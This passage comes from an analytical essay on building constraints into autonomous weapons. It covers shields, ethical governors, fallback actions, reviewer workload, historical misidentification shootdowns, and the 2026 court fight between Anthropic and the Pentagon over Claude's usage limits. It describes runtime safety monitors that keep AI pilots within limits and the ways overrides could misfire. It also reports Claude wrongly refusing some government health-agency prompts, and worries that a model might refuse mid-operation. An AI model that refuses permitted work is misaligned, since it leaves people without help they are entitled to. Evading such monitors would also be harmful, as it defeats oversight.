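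A shield avoids this by working out in advance a set *W* of safe situations. A situation belongs to *W* if it breaks no rule and if the system has at least one action that keeps it in *W*, whatever the surroundings do. In any situation, the shield allows an action only if all of its possible results are in *W*. It leaves the policy's choice unchanged if that choice is allowed, and otherwise substitutes an allowed action. A munition that starts in *W* always has an allowed action left. The munition in this example would turn back 400 metres from the edge.

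The same reasoning could have helped the munition that ran low on fuel and was forbidden both to crash among houses and to fly home through closed airspace. A shield that tracked fuel would have sent it home while a legal route was still in range.

Unlike the limit on average cost, this guarantee covers every mission, but it depends on the model of what the surroundings might do. The munition may drift over the boundary if the model leaves out strong winds, but allowing for every conceivable wind shrinks *W* and forces the munition to stay far from the edge. If a shield enforcing a rule about people allowed for every possibility, it would never permit an attack, just as the absolute ban would not. Shields therefore work best for rules about position, speed, height and fuel, which can be measured with instruments and predicted using physics.

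Current American combat drones use something similar. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) describes Hivemind, Shield AI's software for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Separate safety monitors watch the AI pilot in real time and keep it within predefined limits. The institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) adds that monitors of this kind can switch to a simpler mode or hand control to a person if the software approaches those limits. In both accounts, a human operator supervises the drone, and Hivemind may propose lethal force but not authorise it. The monitors are therefore evidence that engineers can bound how a learned system flies, but not that anyone can bound which targets it attacks, because so far a person makes that decision.

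In February 2026, a Fury drone switched mid-flight from one company's autonomy software to another's and flew the same test mission with both. Being able to swap software keeps an air force from depending on a single supplier, but any constraints built into one company's program are removed along with it. The air force then has to put the constraints in a layer that stays in place, or verify them again for every program it might load. Among related difficulties, the Lieber Institute mentions that companies keep their algorithms secret from reviewers, that over-the-air updates can make the records out of date, and that jamming can disrupt the sensor data the software relies on.

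A shield can also affect what the system learns. If the munition trains with a shield that always turns it back at the boundary, it may never learn to turn by itself, and will fly straight on if the shield fails. If it trains without one, it may learn behavior that the shield then has to interrupt constantly. Penalizing the system each time the shield intervenes during training reduces both problems, but makes the system more cautious.

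### Values instilled by training

Training can also aim at values in general instead of one measurable cost. Developers of language models reward answers that people or other models rate as good, and the model gradually produces more of them. Such a model may generate objections to bombing a hospital even though none of its code mentions hospitals. It may even recognise a hospital that a rule would miss, such as a school where villagers have hung out a bedsheet with a red cross. This kind of training can extend a value to unforeseen cases more readily than any of the other placements can.

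When a model learns a value through training, the value is spread across billions of numbers, and no one can point to the part that contains it. The model has tendencies rather than explicit lists of forbidden and permitted actions. These tendencies make some actions very unlikely in familiar situations but less unlikely in strange ones. Dennis and Fisher think that formal verification of purely learned ethics may be beyond present methods, which leaves testing. They see more promise in systems that learn a ranking of values from people and then write it out as explicit rules. Engineers could check those rules, and the system could recheck them against standard cases whenever they changed.

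Training can also instil preferences that nobody intended. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers think it has grown attached to the sergeant, when the real cause is a reward that gives too much weight to familiar signals. The behaviour is harmless, so no one investigates it. If a weapon acquired an accidental preference, such as one for targets that resemble those in its training data, people might not notice until the weapon killed someone.

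Nallur also notes that designers who use learning still have to decide what to reward, even though learning seems to free them from committing to an ethical theory. The system can learn only from what it can observe, so a weapon that receives no information about who was in a building cannot learn to avoid harming the people inside.

Some developers agree that trained values are not enough for weapons. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (Opinio Juris, 2026) discusses how Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to give up its safeguards on lethal autonomy, arguing that some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably. The article adds that language models produce false and nonsensical output and do poorly on tasks outside their training data, and that the unpredictability of war makes this worse. These are reasons not to let such a model decide alone, but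 they do not rule out using one to propose actions that a governor or a shield then checks. The guarantee would come from the checking program and would hold even if the model's values were bad.

### Checks that share a sensor

An army can place constraints at several points in the same weapon system. Staff could draw the munition's area to avoid the town, training could make it less likely to strike near buildings, and a governor could check each attack. If each constraint failed to protect one hospital in 100, and they failed independently, all three would fail for one hospital in a million.

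The failures of the learned policy, the governor and the area drawn by staff will rarely be independent. A policy and a governor that use the same camera will tend to make the same mistake, such as identifying a hospital as a barracks. Suppose each of the three safeguards fails once in 100 cases. If the policy and the governor always fail together, the governor adds nothing, and all three safeguards fail in one case in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If the staff also drew the area from old pictures taken by a similar camera, the rate could be close to one in 100. An army therefore gains more from a second source of information than from a third check that relies on the same source.

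Arkin designed the governor to draw on intelligence from the wider military network as well as the robot's own sensors, so that a report of a new field hospital could stop an attack that the camera footage supported. But that intelligence reaches the robot through a communications link. If an enemy jams the link, the governor has only the intelligence it has already received and the sensors that led the robot to propose the attack.

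## What the system does when the rules give no answer

A fallback action is what a system does when its constraints rule out the action it proposed or give no answer. For example, a governor that has lost its link may have only a doubtful camera image and a week-old report, which is too little evidence to either permit an attack or rule it out. A weapon already in the air has a fallback even if its designers did not choose one, because continuing on its course is also an action.

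### Three kinds of exception

Rules can conflict and leave no permitted action, as when a radar-hunting munition is too low on fuel to keep searching but is forbidden to crash among houses or fly home through closed airspace. Evidence can also fall short, as when the rules require 90% certainty that a vehicle is a radar truck and the camera image supports only 80%. Finally, the munition may meet a situation its designers never imagined, such as an enemy crew evacuating children from a burning village in a radar truck that is still transmitting.

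Software can easily detect the first two exceptions, because either no action passes the checks or a number is too low. The third is harder to detect because the truck looks and transmits like a legitimate target, so the rules do give an answer, which is to attack. Engineers can add a program that raises an alarm when sensor readings differ too much from the training data, but this truck's readings would not, so nothing would trigger the fallback.

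| Fallback | Rules conflict | Evidence falls short | Nobody foresaw the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No help if the conflict is about where to fly or crash | Safe, unless the delay costs lives | Usually the safest choice |
| Seek more information | Helps only if a new fact removes the conflict | Best while time lasts | Helps only if the system can interpret what it finds |
| Take the least bad option | Works if people have ranked the rules | A bet on the likelier identification | The ranking may leave out what matters |
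| Refer to a person | Works if there is a link and enough time | Works if the person has better information | Best, since a person can recognise something new |

For the munition that is running out of fuel, only a ranking of its constraints or a person can settle what it should do. If its designers ranked avoiding houses above avoiding closed airspace, it flies home through the closed airspace and perhaps causes a diplomatic protest. That ranking is another general judgement made in advance, and the munition can apply it even when its communications are jammed.

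### What it costs to hold fire

Holding fire is the obvious fallback for an attacking weapon, because waiting rarely kills anyone, but it is a much less obvious choice for a defensive one. The air defence system from the earlier example protects 40 people and faces a track that is either a missile or an airliner carrying 150. If the probability of a missile is 0.5, holding fire leads to 20 expected deaths and firing to 77. At 0.9, holding fire leads to 36 and firing to 18.6. A designer may still prefer to hold fire at 0.9, on the view that causing a death is worse than allowing one, but cannot claim that doing so saves the most people.

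Waiting for more information may be better than either firing at once or holding fire. Suppose the system can wait 20 seconds for another sensor to identify the object conclusively, and the delay reduces its chance of stopping a missile from 90% to 70%. It then never hits an airliner, and the expected deaths fall to 10.8. Waiting remains better than firing at once as long as the chance of interception stays above about 48%. Real sensors seldom identify an object with certainty, and a system that always waited for one more reading would in effect hold fire. The designer therefore needs to set a deadline and decide what the system does if it is still uncertain by then.

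A system that refers decisions to a person also needs a deadline and a default for when the person doesn't respond by then. It can hold fire unless the person approves in time, or fire unless the person objects in time. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the first design blocks every referred attack and the second carries them all out, even if the reviewer, the screen and the evidence are identical.

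### How many cases one reviewer can handle

Suppose a commander runs 200 drones and each faces three decisions an hour, for a total of 600. A reviewer needs an average of three minutes to look at the pictures and the map, so one reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary as simple queueing models assume, a drone waits an average of 1/(20 − *n*) hours for an answer, where *n* is the number of cases referred per hour.

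| Share referred | Cases per hour | Average time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 4 minutes |
| 2% | 12 | 7.5 minutes |
| 3% | 18 | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 30 | No stable average: the backlog grows by 10 cases an hour |
| 10% | 60 | No stable average: the backlog grows by 40 cases an hour |

Delays become serious well before the reviewer is fully occupied. At 10%, 120 cases are waiting after three hours, and a new case will wait six hours for review. The reviewer can keep up only by spending a minute or less on each case. Three more reviewers would restore a reasonable pace, but the drones would then save fewer personnel than intended. Even at 1%, an answer takes four minutes on average, which is too slow when a missile will arrive in one minute.

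If jamming cuts the link, the drone needs a second fallback for every decision it would have referred. If it refers 3% of decisions, the other 97% go ahead as before. But if 580 of the 600 decisions are to keep searching and the other 20 are proposed attacks, a system that refers every attack refers only 3.3% of its decisions, yet has no operational autonomy in attacking. To measure that autonomy, an army should count referrals as a share of proposed attacks.

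The share of cases a system refers also changes with conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer software may do better, but any system that refers cases when its certainty drops will refer the most in fog and smoke, when the reviewers' pictures are also at their worst.

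### Decisions made in minutes

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, an automated air defence system, but the captain himself decided to fire, less than four minutes after first treating the aircraft as a possible threat. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

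The machine's data were right and the reports to the captain were wrong, but the reasons remain in dispute. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit what they saw to the attack they expected. Other analysts emphasize the displays, which did not directly show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, or the captain's decision to pursue the boats, which took the ship into Iranian waters. Iran's government called the attack deliberate. The writer P. W. Singer blames too much trust in a computer, because a symbol on the screen marked the aircraft as a fighter and nobody challenged it. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the Navy's finding, since a crew that relied on the altitude data in Aegis would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

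Excessive trust fits the Patriot shootdowns better. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aviators. The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found several causes. The criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and the crew had been trained more to recognise threats than to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not check the track against the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working, though the inquiry could only infer why.

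The software also took the F/A-18 for a missile. How the battery came to fire is less settled. In *Army of None*, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that an order to ready the launchers was enough for the battery to fire, because the system was in automatic mode. A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operation was too automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control. The panel also pointed out that with some 41,000 coalition sorties, even a very rare error was likely to occur.

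More control for operators would not have been enough aboard USS Gettysburg, a cruiser that fired at two American jets over the Red Sea in December 2024. It hit one and narrowly missed the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link had been down for about three hours, that observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the ship's systems classified the two jets as "unknown". Investigators found that the link and the identification equipment were wrongly believed to be working properly, and they called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). Elsewhere in the strike group, a legal officer could see on another screen that a supposed missile was marked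 as friendly. The captain had full authority but worse information than that officer, so a designer who refers doubtful cases to a person should choose someone whose information comes from a different source.

### Advice that looks finished

Automation bias is the tendency to trust what a machine reports and overlook problems it has not flagged. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some with gauges alone and some with an additional computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it noticed 97%. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges contradicting it were reliable. The participants were not air defence crews, but later reviews of such research found the same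 bias in experts and concluded that instructions and training do not reliably remove it.

Evidence from war is less conclusive, because nobody runs the same strike with and without the machine. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

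Two days after that hearing, CNN reported a case in which review caught an error just in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report from that spring, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the sequence of events. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard-format report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more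 closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Keating notes that it is also unclear how the analyst used the chatbot and how officials discovered the error. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out how uncertain their sources are, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The standard format probably made this worse, because a reader who received the chatbot's raw answer might have asked for its sources, while the finished report looked as if an analyst had already checked it.

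Nobody stopped the missile strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war. It killed 157 people by a UN mission's count, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base and was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). According to press investigations, the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled it as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a finding that an analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database, and commanders never saw the note.

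AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school is disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the first suspicions about AI were wrong. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, grouped the strike with earlier American errors, including the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. But in September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and flawed intelligence. Some staff at Central Command had expected the Maven software to flag outdated information, according to a Chinese summary of the American reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.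 According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but in late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry and the role of AI was unresolved.

Whichever account is right, the target does not seem to have triggered any exception. The record was clear, so neither a threshold nor a referral rule would have stopped the strike. A rule about the age of the evidence might have stopped it. If the system had treated targets with imagery more than two years old as below the threshold, a person would have reviewed the school, whose imagery was reportedly seven years old. But old records are common. The Decoder notes that some American target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so such a rule could send reviewers a large share of the list.

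Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This in effect automates the search for more information, which should help if the second check uses a new source, such as a public map that shows a school, but will do little if it rereads the same database.

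The US military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that it made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived. In the two years after, it recorded 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths.

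Most of that increase came from a rise in the number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose only from 0.39 to 0.52. Even that smaller rise may have little to do with AI, because shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia, where strikes had previously required near certainty, an area of active hostilities. Shabibi concedes that AI's role is almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures are evidence against the claim that AI had made strikes safer, but they can't show that it made them more dangerous.

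### The responsibility advisor

An override is a person's power to suspend a constraint or to countermand the system. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed a program to manage overrides for a robot with an ethical governor. They call it the responsibility advisor, and its work begins before the mission. The operator goes through five steps:

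1. Enter a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, which the program verifies over a network.
2. Choose a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. Read and accept, one at a time, every obligation that could require the robot to use lethal force, along with related cases from the news.
4. Read and accept any prohibitions that have changed since the training.
5. Type their name to take responsibility for the mission.

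The program then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor. During the mission, a person can override the governor in either direction, but under very different conditions.

| Override | Who may order it | What the program requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fire although the governor forbids it | Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, by separate coded messages | The operator must read and acknowledge each violated constraint, and the program reports the override to higher authorities |
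| Stop although the governor permits fire | The operator alone | Nothing in advance |

When a person overrides the system to make it fire, the design sends a report to military lawyers and even to international authorities, so that anyone thinking of breaking the laws of war knows that others will find out at once. The robot may never set a rule aside. Arkin and colleagues take this division between person and robot from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows that a statesman facing imminent catastrophe may have to override the laws of war and bear the guilt. They add that it may be wise to leave out the override to fire, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

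That preference suits a drone hunting convoys, the kind of mission they had in mind, but works poorly for an air defence battery. If the governor wrongly blocks a shot at a missile one minute from a town, two people must read the warnings, acknowledge them and send their codes within that minute to override it. A quicker override would also be easier to misuse, so a designer might do better to improve the rule that blocked the shot.

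The paper's logic for combining the two decisions is flawed because an override reverses whatever the governor has set. If the governor withdraws permission to fire a moment before the operator presses stop, the override would switch the weapon on. The requirement for two people should prevent this if the software applies it to every change from "do not fire" to "fire". Separate commands for stopping and firing would be safer.

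When people override the governor to make the robot fire, Arkin and colleagues no longer class the robot as autonomous but as an extension of the soldier, and the people who gave the order take all the responsibility. The objection that human decisions displace the machine's autonomy is therefore correct about these attacks, but it does not extend to attacks made without an override.

There is little evidence that the advisor works. In the published test, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and confirmed that the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. One scenario was the Taliban funeral used to test the governor, and the other was based on a video in which a helicopter pilot receives an order to kill a wounded man. The test did not measure whether the warnings changed anyone's decisions, which the team planned to study next. Research on automation bias gives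 some reason to doubt that they would, since an operator who clicks "next" before every mission may soon stop reading. The advisor also explains only the rules, so it could have told an operator that schools are protected but not that a building on the target list had become a school.

### Three roles for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, derive three roles for people from the purposes of human control. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", a person can be held legally responsible if something goes wrong. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes sure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about human life and dignity.

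One person might fill only some of these roles. A sailor with a few seconds to press an abort button can stop a malfunction, but hardly has time for moral judgement. A commander who sets where a munition can operate and for how long exercises moral judgement and can answer for it, but cannot stop the munition once it is out of contact. A reviewer with 60 cases an hour is in the worst position, because they attract the blame for harm they cannot prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

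Amoroso and Tamburrini want the degree of control to vary with the weapon and its use, but they propose a strict level as the default because, they argue, nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could accept less control only for weapons and uses listed in an international agreement, which would have to reflect a shared conviction that the lower level still preserves all three roles. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. An army with good evidence that an exception is safe must also wait until other states agree, and rivals have little reason to hurry. The philosopher Seumas Miller is more permissive. He argues that even the unpredictability of a weapon that keeps learning does not always rule out its use, if the conditions are restricted enough.

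If human control should vary, the designer has to match it to the mission. On a ship in the open sea, where missiles arrive within a minute and airliners are rare, the system could fire within a risk limit while a person watches and can abort. Near a busy air route, it could check the track again before firing and refer it to a person if time allows. A munition that searches for radars under jamming cannot contact an operator, so it should hold fire in uncertain cases, and human control has to come from the limits set before launch. In each case the system keeps operational autonomy over any decision it does not refer to a person.

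Strikes on fixed buildings allow the most review, because staff can check the targets before the campaign begins. Keating cites a report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If each check took an analyst three hours, the full list would take 3,000 hours, which 25 analysts could finish in three 40-hour weeks. Doing the same work on the day of the strikes would have required 125 people checking around the clock. American doctrine already has such a procedure, called target vetting, but it is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it before the strike on Minab.

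## Who may set, change and remove the constraints

Staff can skip target vetting without breaking any rule, because it is optional. The same is true of any constraint that the people bound by it may drop, so a designer needs to know who can change each one. The manufacturer, the armed force, the commander in the field, the legislature and the states that sign a treaty can all set limits on the same weapon.

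Suppose each authority *i* permits a set of actions *C*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) in situation *s*, and the weapon may do only what all of them permit:

*C*(*s*) = *C*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) ∩ *C*<sub>2</sub>(*s*) ∩ … ∩ *C*<sub>n</sub>(*s*)

If the software applies the strictest limit it has been given, a commander can add to the army's limit but not weaken it. Suppose the army orders the radar-hunting munition to keep its strikes at least 300 metres from inhabited buildings, and a commander orders 500 metres for one mission. The munition keeps to 500. If the commander then changes the order to 100 metres, the army's 300 still applies. Any authority can tighten the limit alone, but loosening it requires the consent of everyone who has set a stricter limit than the proposed one. If the software instead keeps only the latest order, the commander's 100 metres replaces the army's 300, so any commander who disagrees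 with the army's rule can override it.

| Authority | How it sets a limit | Who can loosen the limit | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Contract terms, code, training | The company, or a buyer who changes supplier | With a new contract or version |
| Armed force | Directives, rules of engagement | Its own leaders | Days to months |
| Commander in the field | Area, time and targets of a mission | The commander, within orders from above | Minutes |
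| Legislature | Statute | A later legislature | Months to years |
| States in a treaty | A binding text | All of them by amendment, or one by leaving | Usually a year or more |

Making a limit hard to loosen also makes it hard to correct. If a treaty had set the rule that kept the smart home from turning on its lights during a fire, its designers would have needed a diplomatic conference to fix it. Commanders know the most about the situation and can correct a bad rule fastest, but they are also under the most pressure to drop a good one.

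### Two uses that Anthropic refused

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and the Pentagon, which it supplied, went to court over who sets the limits on Claude's use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used versions built for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These terms caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to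 $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In the notation above, the company's set would then include everything in the law's set. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged draft contract language through the winter. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

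Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

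Hegseth issued the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes that let the government exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts because, according to its appeal brief, the statutes are different legal authorities (Anthropic, 2026). The morning after the designations, Michael was still negotiating with Amodei, sending him revised contract language and writing that the two sides were "very close".

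### Two rulings under two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The procedure was also faulty, because regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute authorised it.

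The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, according to Bot Mutiny's report on the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

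Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the same definition lists acts such as sabotage, Henderson read "manipulate" to mean something deceptive and subversive, which would not cover a supplier that states its restrictions openly and enforces them honestly. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If that is right, American manufacturers can set limits on military use only while the Pentagon tolerates them.

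The two rulings can stand together because the definitions differ, and the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. Only the designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

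### Refusals in the middle of an operation

An army has good reason to fear software that stops working when it is needed. The majority of the appeals court in Washington called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make important operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A milder failure occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar delay would be intolerable during a missile attack.

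The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before it goes into use, but the tests can miss rare refusals. A model that wrongly refuses one request in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 1,000 prompts without refusing any. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao made a similar point at the hearing in Washington in May, calling Claude a "fundamental black box". Even a perfect test would soon be out of date, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas as expecting AI to be totally different three months later.

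These points apply to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. They also concern what training has put into a model, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over a contract. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, Claude would still have had any tendency to refuse certain requests. Lin pointed out that the government, by its own account, would also still have worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. That account is hard to reconcile with the majority's finding in Washington that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

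Hegseth's other argument was about authority and applies however Claude works. Voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight a war, but not a company's executives. An armed force would be hard to run if each of its suppliers could choose which lawful missions to support. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. An air defence crew with a minute to stop a missile could not do that. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

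Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. His main argument against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was that it was not yet reliable enough, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic had trained and tested the model and knew how it failed. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer that sets a maximum speed is not dictating strategy, and a buyer would be foolish to ignore the limit. But a pilot can exceed that speed in an emergency and accept the risk, and the Pentagon wanted the same freedom with Claude.

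Concerns about reliability may no longer apply as models improve, so they are a better reason for a prohibition that Anthropic reviews with each version than for a permanent one. Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values, and it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of rights. The Pentagon was therefore right that the dispute was partly about whose values would govern the use of Claude.

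Even if elected officials should have the final decision, it is unsettled what they may do to a supplier who declines. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to switch. The majority in Washington thought this was not enough, because military contractors had also built Claude into their products, and examining every use would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. Lin answered a similar argument by pointing to ordinary procurement rules that already restrict subcontractors, and found nothing in the record to explain why those rules were inadequate.

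### Limits in a contract and limits on board

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's two prohibitions as purely contractual, and they were never built into a weapon. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude, and once a model is running on military systems, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government version includes a monitor that assigns prompts a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an officer had used Claude to select and attack targets in breach of the terms, the contract would not have stopped the attack. Anthropic could only have complained, sued or withheld the next version. By contrast, a 300-metre rule in the munition's ethical governor blocks a strike even if the contract allows it, as long as the governor has correct information about the buildings.

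The two kinds of limit also affect autonomy differently. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare rules out the whole role, so the objector is right that a model bound by it has no operational autonomy in attacking. The munition keeps that autonomy under the 300-metre rule. An army that cannot get an unrestricted model from one supplier can look for another, but it must still decide which constraints its weapons should follow.

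Trained behaviour is harder to classify, because it sits inside the product but comes from the supplier. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. An army that relies on the model's training for its constraints therefore depends on the supplier to keep them, and an upgrade might make the model more or less cautious. The army can reduce this dependence by keeping its most important constraints in a governor that its own engineers maintain.

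The army could then also remove the constraints without asking anyone. Arkin's design suggests a partial remedy, since it stores constraints from the laws of war separately from those in the rules of engagement. An army could let commanders edit the rules-of-engagement constraints within limits, require a lawyer and a senior officer to approve any change to the laws-of-war constraints, and keep a record of all changes. It would still be supervising itself unless a law required it to show the record to someone outside the army.

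### Rules made in Washington

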